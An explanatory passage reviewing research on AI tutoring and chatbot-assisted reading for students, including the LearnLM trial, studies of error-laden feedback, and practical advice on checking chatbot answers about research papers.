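The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a closely supervised trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes this 2025 trial by Google and Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who answered a question wrongly received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, the tutor was a person. In others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

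| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one follow-up question correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did clearly better than hints and about as well as human tutors. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

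Tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most tiny changes, and the trial reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited or rewritten, about a quarter of the total, so the count leaves out any errors they overlooked in messages they approved. LearnLM also had an easier task than a system that answers from papers, because it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. The trial had no group with an unsupervised AI tutor, so it cannot show how much the supervision helped the pupils.

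Students can also gain from AI without a tutor's supervision. In a randomised experiment with 210 undergraduates, Contractor and Reyes found that access to generative AI increased learning, and the gains remained a week later. The students' essays changed little while they had access, but their style and relevance had improved a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Reyes and Contractor report that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, people with AI summaries spent less time learning. Whether AI helps or harms learning may therefore depend on whether it frees time for reading or replaces it.

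Students who used AI to explain concepts showed a larger later improvement than those who had it generate text. The second group's essays improved immediately, but the improvement disappeared once the students lost access. Students who ask for explanations may be more motivated to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

Reviews that combine many trials are cautiously positive. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025. Language models tended to improve achievement in all four, though with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants. The aids raised knowledge test scores by 0.53 standard deviations on average, or about 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. But the trials varied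 so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model with errors in none, half or all of the messages, and a fourth received no feedback. The groups whose feedback was entirely correct or entirely wrong both improved significantly more than the group without feedback. Learners given entirely wrong feedback were more confused and spent more time on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising that the feedback was inaccurate.

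This result gives little reassurance about chatbots that are usually right. The experiment's summary mentions no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, although with about 63 learners per group, the experiment could have missed a real gain. Occasional errors may be harder to notice than constant ones because the correct answers in between build trust. The summary is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. It first says they rated the entirely wrong feedback most useful, then says perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

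### How harm and benefit can coexist

Chatbots can mislead students badly on particular problems and still help them on average, because most answers are right. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock exam at the University of Munich. About 7% contained an error, or two or three per student on average, although the model had received the correct solutions.

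Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student, which raises the figure. But only one person screened all the feedback, and a second checked just the errors the first had flagged, so some may have been missed. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

Suppose an error-free chatbot would raise a student's accuracy by $g$ percentage points. If a share $e$ of its answers contain an error, and each error costs $h$ points on the problem it concerns, then:

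$$\text{average effect}=g-e\,h$$

If $e$ is 7%, as in Munich, and $h$ is about 35 points, as in the statistics experiment, $e\,h$ is about 2.5 points. The chatbot would then help overall if its correct answers raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different systems and students. Beginners would also lose more than the average, and a student who learns a false rule may keep using it after the exercise.

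### Students who read real papers with a chatbot

Few studies have observed students working with actual research papers. In *A ChatGPT Assisted Reading Protocol for Undergraduate Research Students*, Sambar, Vázquez and colleagues (2024) gave students a shortened biophysics paper and a guide that combined preparation before reading, structured notes and questions to ChatGPT. The students asked ChatGPT for definitions, explanations, summaries and simplifications. All of them used the guide, so the study cannot show whether it improved their understanding.

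Ringer McDonald and Vazquez later used a similar guide in an undergraduate journal club, where students discuss papers (*Benefits and Challenges of Integrating a Generative AI Assisted Reading Guide*). Asking for a definition is less risky than asking for a summary, because a wrong definition may confuse students who are reading the paper, but they can end up reading a wrong summary instead of the paper.

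No published experiment appears to have planted errors in answers about real papers and measured both how many errors students caught and what they learned. Advice for this situation is therefore based mostly on evidence from other tasks.

### What teachers and students can do

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teach the basics before students use the chatbot | Not tested as a teaching sequence, but learners with less prior knowledge lost more from errors |
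| Ask for explanations, not finished text | Larger gains a week later, though the students may have differed in other ways |
| Keep answers short | Tested: learners caught more faulty logic but did not consult other sources more |
| Open the cited passage | Not tested for its effect on learning, and few people open links unprompted |
| Confirm the DOI | Checking links removes most broken ones but does not show that a paper supports a claim |
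| Check tables and sample sizes | Not tested |
| Ask what the answer left out | Not tested |

Tiffany Li, who led both chatbot studies in statistics, suggests that teachers might keep chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic. Students could use them later, for example to prepare for a test, when they know enough to recognise some of the mistakes.

Teachers who run a chatbot for a whole class can collect error reports from students. If 20 students saw the same wrong answer and each independently had a 15% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report would be $1-0.85^{20}$, or 96%. In practice, students who ask different questions get different answers, and they might all miss a subtle error. But even a low detection rate can be useful if someone corrects the answer for the rest of the class.

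A chatbot could also direct students to particular parts of a paper. In Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*, a researcher named Fu imagines a system in which the teacher sets goals for each reading, such as having students engage with the limitations section.

Universities differ in how much they worry about students relying on these tools. HEC Montréal, a business school, tells students to read their papers first, then use NotebookLM to deepen their understanding, with a list of questions they would like to ask the author. It adds that the quality of the results depends on the quality of the texts, which is only partly true, since a system can misread an excellent paper. The University of Virginia's *Using NotebookLM to Boost College Reading Comprehension* says the tool can help a student understand a journal article, but asks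 whether students will come to depend on it too much. The Transmitter's *'Friction-maxxing' in school*, an opinion article about neuroscience teaching, argues that undergraduates should read the original papers because finding a paper's main points is itself a skill they need to learn.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) offers a compromise in six steps. Students read the abstract on their own, examine the tables and figures, and read the introduction and conclusion. They then ask AI to explain unfamiliar terms and methods, and read the methods and results with those explanations. Finally, they write their own conclusions before comparing them with any AI summary. This order protects students from accepting a summary because they have nothing to compare it with. Nobody appears to have tested whether students who follow these steps learn more.

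Checking every claim is rarely practical. Elsevier's experts needed seven minutes per claim, so checking an answer with ten claims would take over an hour, and a student could spend that time reading the paper instead. It makes more sense to check the claims that will go into an essay or that the rest of an argument depends on.

For each of these claims, the student can open the cited passage and read the sentences around it, because the conditions that limit a result often come after it. If the chatbot found the paper on the web, the student can also enter the DOI at doi.org and compare the title, authors and year with those in the reference. In the NASA study, most of the scientists looked for false citation details only when a checklist told them to. Leon and Kudelka's audit of search tools also checked whether the DOI worked and whether the details matched.

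Students need to check numbers in the PDF itself, because text extraction can lose a row or change a digit. Ah-Kim, interviewed in The Cornell Daily Sun's *AI is at its heart and best a tool* (2026), recommends looking at the figures first because models handle text better than charts. With the spaced-practice paper, a student would check how many people took part, who they were, and whether the table has results for any other date.

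To look for omissions, a student can ask the chatbot, "Which results in this paper do not fit your answer?" This may find a result that the first search missed, but it cannot recover a table row lost during text extraction. The student should therefore also skim the paper's headings, tables and limitations for anything the answer did not mention.
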